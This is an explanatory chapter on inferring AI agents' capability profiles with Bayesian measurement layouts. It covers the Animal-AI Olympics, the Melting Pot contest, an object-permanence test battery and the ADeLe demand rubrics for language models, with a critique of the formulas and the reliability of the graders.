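Burden and colleagues infer a profile using Bayes' rule. They start with a prior, which is how plausible each profile is before the test, and multiply it by the probability that an agent with that profile would have produced the observed results. Rescaling these products so that they add up to 1 gives the posterior.

Suppose an agent's navigation capability can only be 1, 2.5 or 4, each equally plausible, and that vision, bias and noise have no effect. The agent reaches a reward at distance 2 and fails to reach one at distance 4.

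| Navigation | Chance of reaching distance 2 | Chance of failing at distance 4 | Both | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 21% |
| 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 42% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 37% |

The middle level is now the most plausible, but two results have not ruled out the others.

The real layout has four continuous unknown quantities. Trying 100 values of each would mean checking 100 million profiles, and every extra quantity would multiply that by 100. The researchers instead used the No-U-Turn Sampler, which moves through the space of profiles and visits each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. It follows paths guided by the slope of the posterior and ends each one when it starts to double back. For each agent, they ran the sampler twice, discarded 1,000 warm-up steps from each run and kept the next 1,000. The mean of the sampled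 values for a capability is its estimate, and their standard deviation measures the uncertainty.

Because the sampler needs slopes, every formula in the layout has to be smooth. A strict rule such as "take the lower of the two" has a kink, which is another reason to express "both are required" as a product. The researchers wrote their layouts with PyMC, a programming library for Bayesian models. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Kinds of Intelligence Team* page on GitHub has lab materials from a 2024 tutorial on the method.

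Comparing the posterior with the prior shows how much the test revealed about an agent. For Juohmaru the answer is not very much:

| | Before the test | After 69 instances |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 2.65 ± 1.53 | 2.50 ± 1.08 |
| Vision | 0.95 ± 0.55 | 0.92 ± 0.44 |
| Bias | 0 ± 1 | 0.14 ± 0.85 |
| Noise | 0.50 ± 0.29 | 0.26 ± 0.17 |

The prior treats every level of a capability as equally plausible, so its average is the middle of the scale. The estimates of Juohmaru's capabilities are still close to the middle, and the uncertainty about its vision has fallen by only a fifth. The results mostly rule out very high and very low levels. Burden and colleagues present Juohmaru as fitting the layout well, because it fails more often as rewards get smaller, more distant or further behind it. But an agent can follow that pattern even if the test doesn't locate its limits precisely.

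### The profiles of 68 contestants

Burden and colleagues inferred a profile for each of the 68 entrants separately, knowing nothing about how their makers had designed them. Navigation and vision tended to be high or low together. In the middle of the ranking, however, entrants with similar scores had quite different profiles:

| Entrant | Success | Navigation | Vision | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
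| AirbrainNM | 54% | 1.50 ± 0.70 | 1.32 ± 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Juohmaru | 54% | 2.50 ± 1.08 | 0.92 ± 0.44 | 0.26 |
| daydayup | 52% | 3.48 ± 1.26 | 0.74 ± 0.46 | 0.48 |
| cocel | 36% | 0.25 ± 0.24 | 1.07 ± 0.51 | 0.26 |
| sparklemotion | 36% | 0.40 ± 0.38 | 0.59 ± 0.45 | 0.31 |

The size of the reward predicted daydayup's results better than the distance to the reward did, so the layout estimates high navigation and low vision for this entrant. For a job with large, distant targets, these estimates favour daydayup over AirbrainNM, even though daydayup's score is slightly lower. The evidence for that choice is weak, since the gap in navigation is only about 1.4 times its own standard deviation.

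The same caution applies to an example in the paper. Thursday succeeded on 30% of the instances and MadStorks on 28%, and their vision is similar. Burden and colleagues say that Thursday navigates much better but that its strong bias to the right cancels this advantage. Thursday's estimated navigation ability is 0.71 ± 0.50 and MadStorks's is 0.39 ± 0.33. These ranges overlap, so the two may well navigate equally badly.

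Low capability estimates can also mean that the layout does not describe an agent well. Sparklemotion's successes had little to do with how near or large the reward was. It reached some distant rewards and missed some near ones, and the layout accounted for this with low capabilities and a fair amount of noise. Its navigation estimate of 0.40 therefore does not mean that it reliably reached rewards closer than 0.40 and missed those beyond. An evaluator should look at the raw pattern of results before reading a capability as a limit. *Not a Number* offers a simple way to do this with a grid that shows the success rate for each combination of two features.

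### Predicting instances the layout has not seen

To test the predictions, Burden and colleagues held out a random 20% of the instances, inferred each profile from the rest and predicted the agent's success on the held-out ones. They repeated this 15 times and evaluated the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better. The baseline predicted the agent's average success for every instance. This baseline scores about 0.25 for an agent that succeeds half the time and about 0.01 for one that succeeds 99% of the time.

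The layout beat the baseline for agents with success rates between 20% and 70%, which made up 33 of the 68 entrants. It gave no such gain for the rest, nearly all of which succeeded more than 70% of the time. Their results leave less to explain, because an agent that almost always succeeds has few failures for the layout to link to any feature.

The 33 entrants may also represent fewer than 33 separate successes. Eleven of them have the same success rate, 26%, and almost identical profiles, which suggests that many teams entered much the same agent. The baseline is also weak, because it uses no information about the instances. Beating it shows that size, distance and position help to predict success. A tougher test would compare the layout with an ordinary statistical model that uses the same features, as a later study did.

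### Problems with the formulas

Burden and colleagues interpret a capability of x as succeeding half the time at a demand of x. This interpretation holds for each factor separately but not for the whole task. If a task requires two capabilities and both equal their demands, each factor is 0.5 and their product is 0.25. To have an even chance of getting the reward, an agent needs factors of about 0.71 each, so both capabilities must exceed their demands by about 0.9. With seven required capabilities, all equal to their demands, the chance of success would be below 1%. An agent's estimated capabilities therefore depend partly on how many others the evaluator has put in the layout, because adding another factor below 1 means the existing capabilities have to be higher to explain the same results.

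A more serious problem is that the published formulas have no slope term, which in effect fixes the slope of the logistic curve at 1 for both capabilities, whatever the units. Measuring the same distances in units a tenth as long would make every number ten times larger and the curve ten times steeper, even though the task was unchanged. In the published formulas, going from the nearest to the farthest reward in front of the agent divides the odds of the navigation factor by about 200, while going from the largest reward to the smallest divides the odds of the vision factor by only about 7. This difference reflects the units of the two scales, not any finding about the agents.

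Without a slope, the formulas also cannot describe the best agents. Trrrr, which succeeded 99% of the time, has an estimated vision of 1.85, and σ(1.85) is 0.86. Even for a reward of the largest size at zero distance, its predicted success is only 84% after including navigation and noise. For a reward in front of it and halfway along both scales, the prediction is 62%. The baseline predicts 99%, so it must do better. With a slope of 5 for vision, Trrrr's vision factor would exceed 0.99 for a reward with a size demand of 0.5.

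The analysis may have used a slope that the paper does not report, since Burden and colleagues say that linking functions can rescale their inputs. There is some reason to suspect this, because the published formulas give Juohmaru a 61% chance of success on the easiest possible centred instance, barely above its 54% average over all 69 instances, which included small and distant rewards. Anyone reusing the layout should estimate the slopes, or at least check that the predicted average success rate matches the observed one.

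The treatment of position has a similar effect. A reward behind the agent at distance 4 counts as 6, which is above the top of the navigation scale, so even an agent with the maximum capability gets a navigation factor of only 0.33. Adding a fixed amount for turning round would be more natural, because turning takes about the same effort at any distance.

The noise term mixes the agent's failure rate, 1 − S, into the predictions, where one might expect its success rate, S. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time regardless of the features, setting the noise to its maximum would make the layout predict a 10% chance of success for every instance. Using S instead would let the layout predict the agent's average success rate when the features explain nothing.

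Finally, the formulas treat the two demands as more separate than they are. Animal-AI gives agents a first-person view, so a distant reward looks smaller than a near one of the same size. An agent with poor eyesight may fail to reach distant rewards because it cannot see them, and the layout will attribute the failure to its navigation. Using the reward's apparent size as the visual demand would probably fix this.

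Evaluators can address all of these problems within the method by adding slopes, changing the noise term or redefining a demand, and then checking whether predictions on held-out instances improve. Because of these problems, the published capability levels are more useful for comparing the entrants than for estimating how far an agent can travel.

### Cooperation in the Melting Pot contest

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied measurement layouts to Melting Pot, a contest that tests whether AI agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners in simulated worlds. They had the scores of 26 entries on 51 scenarios. The contest's organisers had marked each of 16 cooperation demands, such as following a convention or returning a favour, as present or absent in each scenario. The researchers removed duplicate demands and those not associated with lower scores, which left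 seven.

The layout represents each capability as a number θ between 0 and 1, because a capability cannot be a level when demands are only present or absent. This number measures how well the entry copes when the demand is present. When the demand is absent, the layout uses a base rate ρ instead. The expected score is the product of seven such numbers, one per demand.

Tešić and colleagues compared the layouts with a linear regression, two machine-learning models that predict scores from the same demands, and a baseline that always predicts the entry's average. The layouts and the other models beat the baseline for most entries. For several entries, however, none of them predicted well, and the researchers interpreted profiles only where the layout explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores. The test was also fairly easy, because they split the data by blocks of five episodes,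 which left most of the test scenarios in the training data too.

Some lower-scoring entries were better at following conventions and returning favours than some higher-scoring ones. The high scorers had higher base rates, so Tešić and colleagues suggest that some of them did well by excelling where cooperation was not needed. The contest report supports this for the winner, which followed hand-written rules for each simulated world. The base rates are weaker evidence, because the formula uses the base rate, ρ, for every absent demand. The expected score in a scenario with no cooperation demands is therefore ρ⁷ rather than ρ, or 0.48 when ρ is 0.9. Since most scenarios lack most of the demands, ρ affects nearly every prediction, and an entry with high scores will tend to get a high ρ regardless of which scenarios it earned them in.

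The choice of demands also depends on a population, although the method was designed to avoid this. The researchers kept a demand only if scores across the leading entries were lower when it was present, so they might have kept different demands with a different set of entries.

### Layouts for language models

The largest application to language models is by Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. They profiled six models from Google and OpenAI, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and o4-mini, on 19,535 items from existing benchmarks. Two language models had graded the demands of each item on scales from 0 to 5.

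The first difficulty with text benchmarks is that demands tend to rise together. A hard question often requires more planning, working memory and causal reasoning at once, and a model's pattern of successes then cannot show which of them it lacks. Prunty and colleagues therefore merged demands that closely tracked each other, reducing the number from 16 to eight. Planning and spatial reasoning, for example, are now part of one capability, so the layout can no longer show which of the two is weak.

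They also replaced multiplication with a rule called the soft minimum. Where m₁ to m_K are the margins for the K capabilities an item requires,

z = α − (1/τ) × log[(e^(−τm₁) + ... + e^(−τm_K)) / K]

P(success) = σ(z)

The intercept α raises or lowers all predictions together, and τ sets how far capabilities can compensate for each other. When τ is close to 0, z is the average margin plus α, so capabilities fully compensate for each other. When τ is very large, only the lowest margin matters. With τ at 1, α at 0 and margins of 3 and −3, the chance of success is 9%, close to what multiplication gives. If all margins are zero instead, the chance is 50%, however many capabilities the item requires. The soft minimum therefore avoids the midpoint problem in the Olympics formulas.

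To choose τ, Prunty and colleagues simulated 20 agents with known capabilities and checked how well the layout recovered them. Between-agent correlations between true and inferred levels averaged 0.79 with full compensation and 0.84 with τ at 1. Capabilities that almost every item requires gained the most. When margins are averaged, the effect of such a capability is always mixed with the effects of several others, but when the weakest margin dominates, some failures can be traced to that capability alone. They chose τ = 1 because the worst-recovered capability was recovered most accurately at that value. This makes τ = 1 the easiest value to work with, but it isn't necessarily the true one. The simulated agents followed the rule the layout assumed, and Prunty and colleagues leave open whether real models do.

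The profiles of the six models had similar shapes. On average, memory for facts was their highest capability, at 5.59, and object permanence their lowest, at 0.29. The success rates are much closer, at 59% on items that require factual memory and 46% on items that require object permanence, because most items require several capabilities and a failure may be due to any of them. The figure of 5.59 is an extrapolation, since it lies above the top of the demand scale and no item in the test had a merged demand of 5. Levels on different scales are also not equivalent, so the gap between the two figures does not measure how much the models' factual memory exceeds their grasp of object permanence.

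Like the Olympics layout, this one fixes the slope at 1. Prunty and colleagues argue that one agent's results cannot separate a steeper slope from a higher capability. This claim seems too strong when the demand scale is fixed. A logistic curve for one demand has two unknowns, its midpoint and its slope, and results at several demand levels determine both. METR estimates a separate slope for each model in this way. The estimates would be less certain with eight overlapping demands, but 19,535 items provide a lot of evidence.

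The intercept is harder to estimate because adding 1 to all of a model's capabilities and subtracting 1 from α leaves every prediction the same. The results therefore fit a strong model with a low intercept as well as a weaker one with a high intercept. In the simulations, giving each agent its own intercept recovered the shape of its profile well (a correlation of 0.92) but its overall level poorly (0.12). Sharing one intercept among all the agents raised the correlation for overall level to 0.98.

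Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that, with sharing, adding or removing a model can shift the common intercept and with it every other model's level, so levels from separately fitted groups are not comparable. Part of the appeal of layouts for AI was that a model's capabilities should not depend on which other models the evaluator tested, and sharing gives that up.

The Olympics layout avoids the problem by having no intercept. It assumes that each factor is 50% when capability equals demand, which fixes the scale for each agent separately. Prunty and colleagues could do the same by setting α to 0. A model's estimated capabilities would then not depend on which other models the evaluator tested. But if the right α for a model were 1, for example because it can often guess the answer, all of its estimated capabilities would be a full demand level too high.

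## A blind test of the method on object permanence

Nobody knows how well the entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics could see or navigate, so their inferred profiles can't be checked directly. Burden and colleagues therefore ran a second study with simulated agents whose profiles they had specified. The study concerns object permanence (knowing that hidden things still exist), which is harder to separate from other skills than eyesight is.

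### Why finding a hidden reward proves little

An agent that has object permanence may fail to reach a hidden reward because it navigates badly. An agent without object permanence may, for example, reach a reward that rolls left behind a wall because its training rewarded it for going forward a few steps and then turning left. A single success or failure therefore has several possible explanations.

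Early studies concluded that dogs lack object permanence because dogs often failed to find a hidden reward. Researchers put the reward in a container, moved the container to a place the dog could not see, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz report in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* that later research found the container had distracted the dogs, and that several other tests now suggest dogs do have object permanence.

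### The O-PIAAGETS battery

O-PIAAGETS is a collection of object permanence tests in the same simulated arena as the Olympics. It has more than 13,000 task instances that require object permanence and over 250,000 basic ones that don't. Burden and colleagues used 2,188 of these:

| Task | What happens | Reward hidden | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | The reward drops into one of three walled areas | 359 | 239 |
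| Grid | The reward drops into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes | 191 | 239 |
| Chick | The reward rolls away, the lights go out, and it ends up behind a wall | 36 | about 600 |
| Basic | The agent has to reach visible rewards past obstacles, ramps and lava | none | 521 |

The paper lists 1,195 chick controls, but this would make the total 2,780, which doesn't match the total it states. A figure of about 600 fits both the stated total and the simulated agents' success rates.

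In the cup task, which comes from primate research, an experimenter hides a reward under one of three upturned cups and lets the animal lift one. In the simulated version, the agent watches the reward drop out of sight and then has to climb a ramp to reach it. It cannot climb back out of the wrong area, so it gets only one choice. An agent that picks a ramp at random will be right a third of the time. In the controls, the walls are transparent or missing. An agent that also fails these probably has trouble with ramps, lava or navigation, regardless of what it understands about hidden objects.

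Psychologists have used versions of the cup task with infants, primates and parrots, but *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuing controversy over how animals and infants keep track of hidden objects.

The chick task adapts Chiandetti and Vallortigara's experiment with newly hatched chicks. The lights go out while the reward is still rolling, and when they come back on, the agent has to work out which wall could be hiding it. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that this task and the two dropping tasks guard against different shortcuts. An agent that goes to the place where it last saw the reward can do well on the cup and grid tasks, but the blackout defeats this strategy. An agent that always goes behind the largest wall can solve many chick tasks, but this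 doesn't help in the cup task, where the walls are equally wide, or in the grid task, which has no walls.

### Turning object permanence into a number

Psychologists usually describe object permanence as present or absent, whereas the measurement layout gives it a level. Burden and colleagues based its demand on three features of an instance: whether anything hides the reward, how long the reward stays hidden (T, up to 4 seconds), and in how many other places it could be (P, from 1 to 11). The count seems to leave out the correct place, since the largest grid has 12 holes. The main text describes this linking function:

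object permanence factor = σ(M − T) × σ(C − T × P)

Here σ is the logistic curve, M is the agent's memory capability in seconds, and C is its object permanence in seconds times places. If nothing hides the reward, the factor is 1. The layout multiplies this factor by others for vision and for navigation on flat ground, ramps, platforms and lava. In total, the layout has seven capabilities, a left–right bias and a noise level.

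Multiplying time by the number of other possible places is hard to justify. A reward hidden for 4 seconds with two other possible places has a demand of 8, and so does one hidden for 1 second with eight. Burden and colleagues offer no evidence that these are equally demanding. Time also counts twice, because it already appears in the memory factor. An agent may also understand that the reward still exists but forget which of 12 holes it fell into, in which case the number of places measures memory for locations more than object permanence.

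The paper's appendix gives a different formula, which uses a fixed 4 seconds instead of the actual time:

object permanence factor = σ(M − T) × σ(C − 4P)

In this version C depends only on the number of places, and each extra place divides the odds by about 55. An agent with C = 14 has an 88% chance of meeting the object permanence demand with three other places and a 12% chance with four, so the capability is almost a cut-off on the number of places. The exact formula used in the analysis is unclear, because the appendix gives 48.4 as the maximum for C but the published estimate for the best agents is 50.

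For ramps, platforms and lava, the layout uses a number from 0 to 1 for the agent's chance of coping when the obstacle is present. A simpler design within this layout would give object permanence the same form, with a separate capability for keeping track of many places.

### Thirty agents with known profiles

The researchers split into two teams. Team A invented 30 agents and generated their results, and Team B built the layout and tried to work out what each agent was like. Both teams knew the battery, but Team B did not know how Team A had designed the agents.

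Each of these agents was a rule that set the probability of passing each instance. Team A used the rules to generate successes and failures, so no agent moved through the arena. Five were reference agents, such as one that passed everything and one that passed half of all instances at random. Eleven had object permanence but also a particular weakness. Agent 6, for example, passed 95% of instances without lava and 10% of those with it. Twelve passed only certain types of task, and two mimicked object permanence.

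Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly, according to the researchers' own qualitative comparison. It identified all five reference agents and most of the specific weaknesses. For agent 6, the layout estimated an 8% chance of coping with lava, close to the designed rate.

The researchers also compared the inferred levels with the true ones, after rescaling each capability to run from 0 to 1. The table shows the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors. Team A had built 13 of the agents using only features in Team B's layout.

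| Capability | Error, all 30 agents | Error, 13 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Navigation on flat ground | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Lava | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 |

An error of 0.28 is large. Guessing 0.5 for every agent would give an error of 0.29 if the true levels were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The same guess would give an error of 0.5 if every level were either 0 or 1, so the result looks better if most agents clearly had or clearly lacked object permanence. The two figures for object permanence imply an error of about 0.35 for the other 17 agents, whose designs used something missing from the layout. The layout's estimates for vision were worse for the 13 agents than for all 30.

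Some errors arose because the two teams disagreed about what object permanence means, even though they worked on the same project. Team A designed agent 17 to have object permanence but a poor memory, and agent 18 to have it but get confused when there were many hiding places. In Team B's layout, a long delay or a large number of hiding places is part of the demand for object permanence, so Team B rated both agents lower on it. Burden argues that a construct needs a shared understanding of its meaning as well as evidence of validity.

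As in the Olympics study, the layout also had to predict results for held-out instances. Its Brier scores were better than the average-success baseline's for 21 agents, the same for four and worse for five. Those five included both mimics and the perfect agent, for which the baseline makes no errors.

### Agents that go where they last saw the reward

The two mimics, agents 15 and 16, go to where they last saw the reward. Agent 15 passes every instance where this works and fails the rest, for a success rate of 99%. Its inferred object permanence was 50, the same as the perfect agent's, and Team B concluded that it had the capability. Agent 16 passes 95% of the instances where the strategy works and 25% of the others. Team B concluded that it too had object permanence, along with a slight bias to the left.

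Only some of the 36 chick tasks with a hidden reward can expose this strategy, and all 36 make up less than 2% of the test. The layout also had no feature that distinguished these tasks from others with a hidden reward, so it could treat the failures as noise. Burden and colleagues suggest giving such instances more weight when the other results are good.

It would also help to record whether each reward ends up where the agent last saw it. Suppose an agent passes 95% of the other tasks with hidden rewards but fails all five in which the reward moved after the agent last saw it. If its success rate were the same for both kinds, the chance of five failures would be about 1 in 3 million. A few well-chosen instances can therefore reveal a failure that is hard to see in the average over all 2,188. But this works only for shortcuts that the evaluator has thought of, and a trained agent may have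 found others.

### A good prediction with the wrong explanation

Agent 23 passes the basic and cup tasks and fails nearly everything else. Team B's layout did not include task type as a feature, so it had to explain this pattern another way. The cup task is the only one of the three object permanence tasks without platforms, and Team B concluded that agent 23 had low object permanence and trouble with platforms.

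This explanation was wrong, but the predictions based on it were almost perfect. The layout's Brier score for agent 23 was 0.012, compared with 0.250 for the baseline. In the battery, the presence of platforms separated the tasks the agent passed from those it failed, and the held-out instances came from the same battery. If an evaluator built a cup task with a platform, the layout would predict failure and agent 23 would pass.

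Agent 8 usually fails if the object hiding the reward is bright green. The layout included neither colour nor any feature that could serve as a proxy for it. Team B inferred a slight weakness with lava, and the predictions were a little worse than the baseline's (0.109 against 0.103). Poor predictions can thus alert an evaluator to a missing feature, but a layout can be incomplete even when its predictions are good. The battery would need cup tasks with platforms, and grid or chick tasks without them, to distinguish between the explanations of agent 23.

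### From simulated agents to real ones

Recovering known profiles is a reasonable first check. If Team B had failed even with agents that depended only on features in its layout, there would be little reason to trust the method with real agents. The exercise also revealed faults, such as the missing features, that the researchers could not have confirmed with agents whose true profiles were unknown.

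The blind test does not establish that the battery measures object permanence in real systems. Team A decided by definition which agents had the capability, so a correct answer from Team B means that the layout recovered the definition from the results. Whether a real agent needs object permanence to pass the cup task depends on how well the tasks and controls rule out other ways of passing. Real agents may also fail in ways that depend on features nobody has listed. In that respect they are probably more like the 17 agents with an error of about 0.35 than the 13 with an error of 0.13.

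### Trained agents and children

In a 2024 study, Voudouris and colleagues used O-PIAAGETS to test agents that actually moved through the arena. They trained ten agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Five used an algorithm called PPO, and five used Dreamer-v3, which also learns to predict how its surroundings will change. The agents attempted 4,202 tasks, 1,830 of which required object permanence. Thirty children aged four to seven played up to 51 of the same tasks.

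For comparison, the researchers included agents that acted at random and a hand-written "heuristic" agent, which approaches any reward it can see, avoids lava and steers around walls. The heuristic agent has no memory, so it cannot have object permanence. The researchers compared success rates by regression and did not fit a measurement layout. These are some of the success rates, with the controls first in each pair:

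| Test-taker | Cup: visible / hidden | Grid: visible / hidden | Chick: visible / hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 13% / 7% | 9% / 3% | 7% / 3% |
| Dreamer 1 | 4% / 2% | 44% / 4% | 13% / 7% |
| Dreamer 3 | 1% / 0% | 70% / 6% | 41% / 21% |
| Heuristic agent | 42% / 11% | 58% / 4% | 68% / 49% |
| Children | 47% / 61% | 71% / 69% | 71% / 68% |

Voudouris and colleagues concluded that only the children showed robust object permanence. The grid task provides the best evidence about the trained agents. Dreamer 3 had practised on the control tasks, which may explain its 70%, but Dreamer 1 had trained only on basic tasks and still reached the visible reward far more often than the hidden one. However, the holes in the controls are shallow, so Dreamer 1 may have avoided deep holes for some reason other than a lack of object permanence.

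The cup results provide little evidence about object permanence in the trained agents, because Dreamer 1 and Dreamer 3 almost always failed even when they could see the reward. An agent with no memory passed 49% of the chick tasks with hidden rewards, so a success rate around that level on those tasks is no evidence of object permanence.

The study is also weak evidence about what reinforcement learning can achieve. The agents trained for 2 to 10 million steps, and several became much worse at the basic tasks after moving on to harder ones. Dreamer 1 passed 80% of the basic tasks, but no other Dreamer agent passed more than 18%. Voudouris and colleagues limit their conclusion to the training they used.

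### Language models and video models

Language models can also control an agent in Animal-AI. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 40 tasks from the Olympics, four from each of ten levels. Each model attempted every task three times. It received an image of the arena and replied with short commands to think, turn a given number of degrees or go a given distance. Fifty-nine children aged six to ten had already played the same tasks.

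The models passed some of the simplest tasks and did much worse on later levels. On level 8, which covers object permanence and working memory, they succeeded only occasionally, about as often as the ten best Olympics entrants. The children did better at every level. Showing the models a worked example made no notable difference on the first three levels, where the researchers tried it.

These results can't show whether the models lacked object permanence. Level 8 consisted of four tasks, or 12 attempts per model, and had no matched controls. The models also faced demands that the children did not. They saw a new image only after a whole series of commands, so a model that turned 180 degrees could miss a reward that lay partway through the turn. They often narrowly missed a reward they were heading for, and they could send at most 30 sets of commands. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that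 in some tasks, controlling the agent may have been harder than the reasoning, and they propose using O-PIAAGETS next. All three models are now several generations old.

Recent work tests models that generate video. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a 300-question test of object permanence and solidity (the fact that objects cannot pass through each other). Human judgements were used to give 14 models an Elo rating, a relative score also used in chess. The paper also released 1.5 million training samples and reports that a model trained on them did best in its category. The test and the training data draw on the same six families of tasks, so the model would need to be tested on hidden objects in a different kind of task to find out whether it had learned more than those families.

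## Demand rubrics for language models

Most tests of language models consist of written questions, which rarely have a physical property that can serve as a demand. An evaluator can count the words in a question about contract law, but a short question may depend on an obscure exception and a long one on a rule that every student knows. Counting steps doesn't work well either, because two people may divide the same argument into different numbers of steps. METR's measure, human time, does apply to text, but a single figure can't show whether a task takes long because it requires rare knowledge, hard reasoning or a lot of typing.

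ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) uses graded levels instead of a unit. Zhou and colleagues presented it in a March 2025 preprint and in *Nature* in 2026, in the study that also regraded the disputed reasoning benchmarks. They wrote a rubric for each of 18 demands and had a language model apply the rubrics to 16,108 test items. ADeLe rates a model's capabilities on the same 18 scales. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four of these scales, and a new question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, and the likely reason is that the question demands level 4 on the second scale, where the model has only level 2.

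### Eighteen rubrics

Eleven of the scales cover general capabilities such as comprehension and logical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues adapted them from an earlier list that drew on human psychology, animal research and AI. The list leaves out working memory and processing speed, which they consider uninformative about AI systems. Five more cover fields of knowledge, and the last two, atypicality and volume, cover features that make an item harder without requiring more thought or knowledge.

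Each rubric defines a demand, describes levels from 0 to 5+ and gives three example items for each level. Level 0 means an item doesn't require the capability, and 5+ covers everything from level 5 upwards. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, quotes some of the examples for spatial and physical reasoning. Copying text without regard to its layout is at level 0, picturing where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind at level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine at level 5. Most of the knowledge scales follow schooling, from elementary school at level 1 to graduate study at level 5. Zhou and colleagues also intended the levels to reflect how rare success is among people, a separate claim that has to be tested with human data.

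The items come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which the researchers took mainly from the 2024 proceedings of AI conferences. They include law school admission questions, olympiad mathematics, medical calculations and questions about dates. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded each item on one scale at a time. Given the rubric and the item, it reasoned step by step and then gave a whole number from 0 to 5. Grading every item on all 18 scales produced 289,944 grades.

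The table shows GPT-4o's grades for two items, a simple question about a population and a medical question about a 58-year-old man:

| Scale | What the item requires | Population question | Medical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | Finding specific elements in the material | 0 | 2 |
| Verbal comprehension | Understanding text | 1 | 3 |
| Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words | 1 | 1 |
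| Conceptualisation and abstraction | Forming new concepts and analogies | 0 | 0 |
| Identifying relevant information | Recognising what helps to solve the task | 2 | 2 |
| Critical thinking | Monitoring one's own thinking | 1 | 2 |
| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Judging what one does and doesn't know | 1 | 1 |
| Mind modelling | Working out what others believe and want | 0 | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | Applying rules to premises | 1 | 3 |
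| Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Spatial and physical reasoning | Predicting how objects relate and interact | 0 | 0 |
| Applied sciences | Knowledge of medicine, law or engineering | 0 | 5 |
| Everyday knowledge | Things most people in a society know | 1 | 0 |
| Formal sciences | Knowledge of mathematics, logic or computing | 1 | 2 |
| Natural sciences | Knowledge of physics, chemistry or biology | 0 | 4 |
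| Social sciences and humanities | Knowledge of history, psychology or art | 0 | 0 |
| Atypicality | Coping with an uncommon item | 0 | 3 |
| Volume | Getting through a large amount of work | 1 | 2 |

According to these grades, the medical question is hard mainly because of the knowledge it requires, so a model that fails it may still reason well.

### Atypicality, volume and unguessability

The atypicality rubric is meant to catch contamination, so it grades how unlikely the item is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet. But the grader sees only the item and has to guess what the training data contain. GPT-4o gave a 5 to a question about where the film director Lotte Reiniger lived in 1980–81, while human graders gave it a 3. Even a very unusual question may be in the training data of every recent model if a popular benchmark has published it.

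Volume covers what Zhou and colleagues call amalgamation, making an item harder by adding more to it. An exercise of ten additions, for example, gives a model ten chances to make a mistake, though each addition is no harder than it would be alone. A test that gives credit only if all ten answers are correct would therefore understate the model's capability.

The volume scale is based on the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs to read and complete the task. Above the lowest levels, each level represents about ten times as much time as the one below, and level 5 starts at 16 hours of work. METR's time horizon, published a few weeks after the ADeLe preprint, is a similar measure. The main difference is that METR times people on most of its tasks, whereas in ADeLe, GPT-4o estimates the time from the text.

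A 19th scale, unguessability, runs from 0 to 100 and gives the percentage chance of getting an item wrong by guessing or by following obvious cues. A question with four equally plausible options has a value of 75, one with ten has a value of 90, and a good open-ended question is close to 100. Offering a few possible answers makes an item easier to mark but also easier to get right by luck, a distortion called funnelling. Because unguessability describes the format of an item, it isn't a demand, and models have no capability level for it.

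### Whether the grades are reliable

To check GPT-4o's grades, five people graded 50 items on each scale. They then used the Delphi method, in which graders compare their ratings and revise them until they reach a consensus. The researchers measured agreement with an index called r_WG:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the grades) / (variance expected from random grading)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers generally regard 0.7 as good. Agreement among the five people averaged 0.83 before they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86 and was lowest, at 0.75, for knowledge of applied sciences.

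These values allow for more disagreement than one might expect. If random grading means choosing each of the six levels equally often, its variance is about 2.9. GPT-4o would then average 0.86 if it matched the consensus on half of the items and differed by one level on 40% and by two levels on 10%, and two levels is a large difference on a six-level scale.

Some of the differences were larger still. The human raters decided that a question about the results of fertilisation required no knowledge of applied sciences, whereas GPT-4o put it at level 4. Zhou and colleagues list several items that GPT-4o graded at least two levels above the consensus, and say they found none that it graded at least two levels below. Errors in this direction make the tested models look more capable, because a model that answers an overgraded item correctly gets credit for meeting a demand that the item doesn't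 have.

When Zhou and colleagues tried other graders, the average agreement with the human consensus was 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.74 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They also had GPT-4o regrade 200 multiple-choice questions with the options in a different order, which should not change the demands. The two sets of grades had an average agreement of 0.92, which the researchers describe as near perfect. By the formula above, however, agreement would be about 0.92 if half of the grades had moved by one level. Everyday knowledge was the least stable scale, at 0.74.

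A single grade is therefore rough, though averages over hundreds of items can be useful as long as the errors don't all go the same way. Because the grades depend on GPT-4o, though not on other models' scores, an evaluator who switches to a newer grader should also check that the levels haven't shifted.

High agreement wouldn't make the grades valid, because graders who read the same rubric can agree on a level that has little to do with what makes an item hard for a model. Five people are also unlikely to include experts in medicine, law, chemistry and olympiad mathematics. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the levels. They take the agreement as evidence that people can understand the scales, and cite the accuracy of predictions as further support.

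### Reading a capability from a curve

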